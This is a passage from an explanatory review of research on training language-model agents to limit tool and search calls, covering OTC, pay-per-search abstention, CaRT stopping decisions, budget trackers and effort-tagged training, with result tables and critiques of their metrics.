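which is 1 when m equals n and 0.87 when m is twice n. This version therefore charges nothing for a search that every successful attempt has needed.

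The experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Natural Questions mostly contains questions about single facts, while HotpotQA contains questions that combine two. Each entry gives the share of correct answers and the average number of searches.

| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions, Search-R1 | Natural Questions, OTC | HotpotQA, Search-R1 | HotpotQA, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3%, 1.74 | 35.5%, 1.01 | 27.9%, 1.72 | 26.0%, 1.03 |
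| 3B, GRPO | 40.4%, 1.43 | 44.4%, 1.01 | 31.2%, 1.80 | 36.5%, 1.39 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9%, 3.28 | 44.6%, 1.04 | 38.0%, 3.74 | 38.3%, 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9%, 1.70 | 44.4%, 0.99 | 34.1%, 2.11 | 36.6%, 1.01 |

OTC cut searches in every test and usually kept or improved accuracy. It also changed the prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary, which may explain some of the reduction. On Natural Questions, the models averaged close to one search per question, so they may have searched exactly once regardless of what was asked.

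On five question sets outside the training data, the 7B model trained with PPO searched more when questions needed several steps. It made about 1.1 searches per question on the two sets of mostly single-fact questions and 1.8 to 1.9 on the three multi-step sets. It also scored higher than Search-R1 on all five.

OTC cut a 7B mathematics model's calls to a code runner from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, and left its score unchanged at 36.7%. On the 2025 AIME, the model's score fell from 26.7% to 23.3% with OTC, but that is a difference of only one problem, because each year has 30. *AdaTIR* (2026), a successor that takes problem difficulty into account, reports a gain of 6.6 points over its baseline on the 2024 problems with 44% fewer calls. That gain is only two problems, so it warrants the same caution.

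Wang and colleagues put most weight on "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls, which rose by up to 215%. This measure favours agents that rarely search. An agent that answers half its questions correctly and searches once every ten questions scores 5, while an agent that answers every question correctly with one search each scores 1. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each search is priced at 0.1, the second agent nets 0.9 per question and the first nets 0.49.

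The constant c sets how fast the reward falls with each call, but it isn't part of the model's input. OTC therefore produces a model that calls less often, and changing c requires retraining.

### A search fee that reveals what a model doesn't know

A model that searches only when it has to must be able to tell which answers it already knows. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, use this so that the same training also teaches the model when to abstain from answering. They penalize the model for searches during training, then remove the search engine and treat any attempt to search as "I don't know".

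They first trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model with OTC and found that it made exactly one search on every question in Natural Questions. To change this, they added a warm start, in which the model first learns from examples with different numbers of searches. They also tried two harsher rewards. One shrinks exponentially with the number of searches. The other, a strict version of OTC, rewards a search only if no attempt answered the question correctly without one. The table shows how often each model searched.

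| Training | Natural Questions: none | Natural Questions: one | HotpotQA: none | HotpotQA: one | HotpotQA: two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC | 0% | 100% | 19.5% | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Warm start, OTC | 0.2% | 99.8% | 23.5% | 41.7% | 34.8% |
| Warm start, exponential | 35.2% | 64.8% | 23.7% | 45.5% | 30.8% |
| Warm start, strict | 36.4% | 63.5% | 28.9% | 34.7% | 36.4% |

On HotpotQA, the warm start was enough to get the model to search for some answers and give others from memory, and accuracy was more than 8 points higher than with OTC. On Natural Questions, only the harsher rewards got the model to answer some questions from memory, as the example with two prices would suggest. The strict version chose those questions well, getting 57.4% of them right, compared with 55.8% of the questions it looked up.

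Its overall accuracy on Natural Questions was still 2.5 points lower than OTC's, but it made 0.36 fewer searches per question. That trade is worthwhile only if a search costs more than about 7% of the value of a correct answer. When searches are cheap and the question is important, searching every time would be better.

Without the warm start, the harsher rewards sometimes stopped the model from searching at all. On 2Wiki, another set of two-step questions, accuracy was about 10% under both harsher rewards, compared with 39.6% under OTC.

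Gul and colleagues also replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer. Every model learned to ask for help on every question within 50 training steps. They attribute this to poor exploration, since the best policy would still answer known questions without help. But with a small penalty for asking, always asking is close to the best policy. If asking reduces the reward by 10% and always leads to the right answer, the model should answer alone only when it is more than 90% sure. Poor exploration better explains the result under the strict reward, which gives no reward when the model asks for help it didn't need.

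The strict model judged its own knowledge well. With search removed, it declined 85.4% of the Natural Questions it could not answer and about 19% of those it could. A model trained specifically to decline, using data on what it knew, declined 84.5% and about 13%. The strict model came close to this without needing such data. More reasoning doesn't seem to produce the same skill, since Xie and colleagues found that models with search declined fewer unanswerable questions as their reasoning effort rose.

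The skill partly carried over to new questions. After training on HotpotQA, the strict model declined 80% of the Natural Questions it could not answer and 28% of those it could, while the OTC model declined nearly everything. But a model trained on 2Wiki, where every question has two steps, did badly on single-fact questions. Each of the three charges produced a separate model, so these experiments compare charges set before training and don't show how one model responds when its charge changes.

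### Learning what one knows in a team

Eisenstein and colleagues used their search price in a game played by several copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B. One copy receives a question but has no tools, so it asks two helpers. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other medical abstracts. Each helper either answers confidently or marks its answer as uncertain. All the copies share one reward, which is the score of the final answer minus the total price of the searches.

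Their analysis of a simplified version shows why a helper can earn more by being honest. Suppose a search with the right tool gives a correct answer 80% of the time, a search with the wrong tool 30%, and a guess 25%. Both helpers earn 1 if the final answer is right, and each loses 0.1 if it searches. If the helper with the wrong tool searches and answers confidently, the asker has two confident answers and must pick one at random, so that helper's expected reward is 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. If it guesses and admits to guessing, the asker takes the other helper's answer, and its expected reward is 0.8.

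A confident answer indicates the better source only when the tools differ enough in accuracy. If the two searches were right 80% and 75% of the time, either helper would be willing to let the other search. The game would then have two stable outcomes, and in one of them the helper with the slightly worse tool would do all the searching.

To avoid training on lucky guesses, Eisenstein and colleagues chose games by the average reward of each sequence of actions, as Berant and colleagues later did for clarifying questions. They trained one model on all the roles, then tested it alone. They report that the model became much better at judging when to search and at expressing uncertainty, and that the improvement carried over to two sets of questions outside the training data.

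Helpers had to pass the question to the search tool word for word, so the model learned when to search but not what to search for. The price was a setting in the training program. The example prompts contain the question and the other copies' replies but not the price, so the model would not see a later price change.

### Pairs of cases with and without enough information

A model can learn a poor shortcut for when to stop, such as stopping once a conversation is long. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, try to prevent this with pairs of cases that are almost identical. Their stated goal is to maximise

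γᵗ × reward for the final answer

where t is the step at which the model stops and γ, at most 1, penalises delay.

Their main task is medical diagnosis from simulated conversations. After every question and answer, another model attempts the diagnosis 50 times, which gives a success rate at that point. When a question raises this rate by at least 50 percentage points, they label the conversation "terminate" there. They then replace that question with a less useful one, so that the success rate is below 30%, and label the new version "continue". GPT-4o writes a reason for each label, and the small model Qwen2.5-3B learns from both the labels and the reasons.

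In tests on new cases, CaRT beat a fixed rule that always stopped after the number of questions CaRT asked on average. A model given ordinary training on the same number of unpaired examples did about as well as the fixed rule, and mostly became more likely to stop as conversations grew longer. On skin diseases, which were not in the training data, CaRT's advantage was smaller, while the untrained model and the one with ordinary training did worse than the fixed rule. CaRT also saved tokens on competition mathematics, where the model had to decide when to stop thinking.

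The pairs seem to matter more than the written reasons. On 102 conversations, half of them altered, the untrained model made the right choice 56.7% of the time and CaRT 66.3%. A version trained on the pairs without reasons reached 84.9%. Liu, Qu and colleagues suggest that this version had overfitted, because a classifier trained on the models' internal states did better on CaRT's. But the classifier test used about 30 conversations, and the margins of error overlap.

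The price in CaRT's stated goal, γ, doesn't affect the labels. A success rate that jumps from 5% to 55% produces the label "terminate", even if γ is low and one more question would raise the rate to 90%. In an optional round of reinforcement learning, the reward favours stopping whenever the success rate is at least 50%, whatever the value of γ. The tests also left out conversations in which the success rate never reached 10%, so they don't show whether the model would give up on a hopeless case. CaRT teaches a model to recognise that it has learned something decisive, which is useful at any price, but the model can't adjust by asking fewer questions when the price rises.

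### Showing the agent its remaining budget

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and tell it how many calls it has left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Budget Tracker, a short note after every tool result that gives the number of calls used and remaining. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching. The call limit applies separately to searches and to opening pages.

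| Prompt | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| Ordinary | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| Ordinary | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Without the note, the agent hardly used the larger limit. It stopped after about 14 searches on average, because it thought it had found the answer or because it was stuck. With the note, accuracy rose from 12.8% at a limit of 10 to 14.6% at a limit of 100. The note made only a small difference in any one test, but it helped in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

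A fuller system, BATS, also factors the remaining budget into its planning and its checks of proposed answers. It reached 24.6% at a limit of 100, but only 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, so using the rest of the budget for new attempts helped.

These agents respond to a changed budget without new training, but a budget gives them a different incentive from a price on each call. Each question has its own allowance and unused calls are lost, so the agent has no reason to save a call that has any chance of helping. The note even includes an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. A user who pays for each search would want the agent to stop earlier.

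The benefit may also depend on the model. In a later experiment, *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that stating a budget in the prompt lowered the success rate of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 40.2% to 35.4% and slightly raised the number of calls. The lack of a running count in the prompt may be part of the reason.

### One model trained at several prices

Ye and colleagues come closest to testing whether a trained search agent responds to a new price. They train one model at several prices, and the user chooses between two of them by putting a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt. A right answer earns

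1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))

where u is the cost of the attempt and γ is larger for the low-effort tag. The cost is the number of calls, with repeated calls counted twice, divided by an estimate of how many the task needs. The formula then adds the share of the necessary evidence that the agent failed to find.

Suppose a task needs four calls and γ is 1, the default when the prompt has no tag. A correct answer with all the evidence earns 1 after four calls, 1.23 after two and 0.62 after eight. A lucky guess without any calls earns only 1, because all the evidence is missing. A wrong answer earns partial credit for the evidence found, but always less than a correct answer.

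To stop the model from abandoning its tools, they add a known successful attempt to every group that the training compares. If all the model's own attempts fail without calling a tool, the added attempt raises the group's average, so the failed ones score below it. The precaution seems worthwhile, because when they trained a 27B model with OTC, its calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after 300 steps, and they had to test an earlier version. Their own models kept calling tools throughout.

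The table shows success rates and average calls on GAIA, a set of 165 long tasks that need several tools.

| Model | Untrained | OTC | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.3 | 28.1%, 4.1 | 31.9%, 5.0 | 31.9%, 7.6 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.3 | 40.6%, 5.0 | 39.8%, 3.4 | 43.8%, 4.4 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.7 | 52.1%, 5.6 | 57.4%, 5.2 | 54.7%, 6.1 |

Many of the removed calls were wasted. The untrained 9B model reached the 20-call limit on 15.6% of its attempts and almost always failed on those. With the low-effort tag, the trained model reached the limit on 1.4%. A language model classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats and another 20% as adding nothing new, but 21% as necessary.

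The high-effort tag produced more calls at every model size. The extra calls raised the success rate only for the 9B model, and the 27B model did better with fewer calls. The wording of the tag explains most of the difference in calls. Even the untrained 9B model made 0.76 fewer calls with the low tag than with the high one. The gap was 0.84 calls after training with the same price for both tags, and 1.02 after training with different prices. It grew more as a share of all calls, because the trained models make far fewer calls.

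The trained models also cut back on calls for questions where doing so lowered their success rate. Ye and colleagues had chosen training tasks whose known solutions used at least five calls, many of them unnecessary. On 2Wiki, where most questions need only two steps, the 9B model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with the low tag and to 70.4% with the high tag. The 4B and 27B models held up better on such questions.

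The model was trained with both tags and tested with the same four tools it had trained on, so the results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar price or tool. The model that Berant and colleagues trained to ask clarifying questions was given each penalty as a number in its prompt, and it did adjust to penalties outside its training. A tag with two settings can't express a change such as a tripling in the price of a search, but a search agent trained on a wide range of numerical prices might learn to adjust to new ones.
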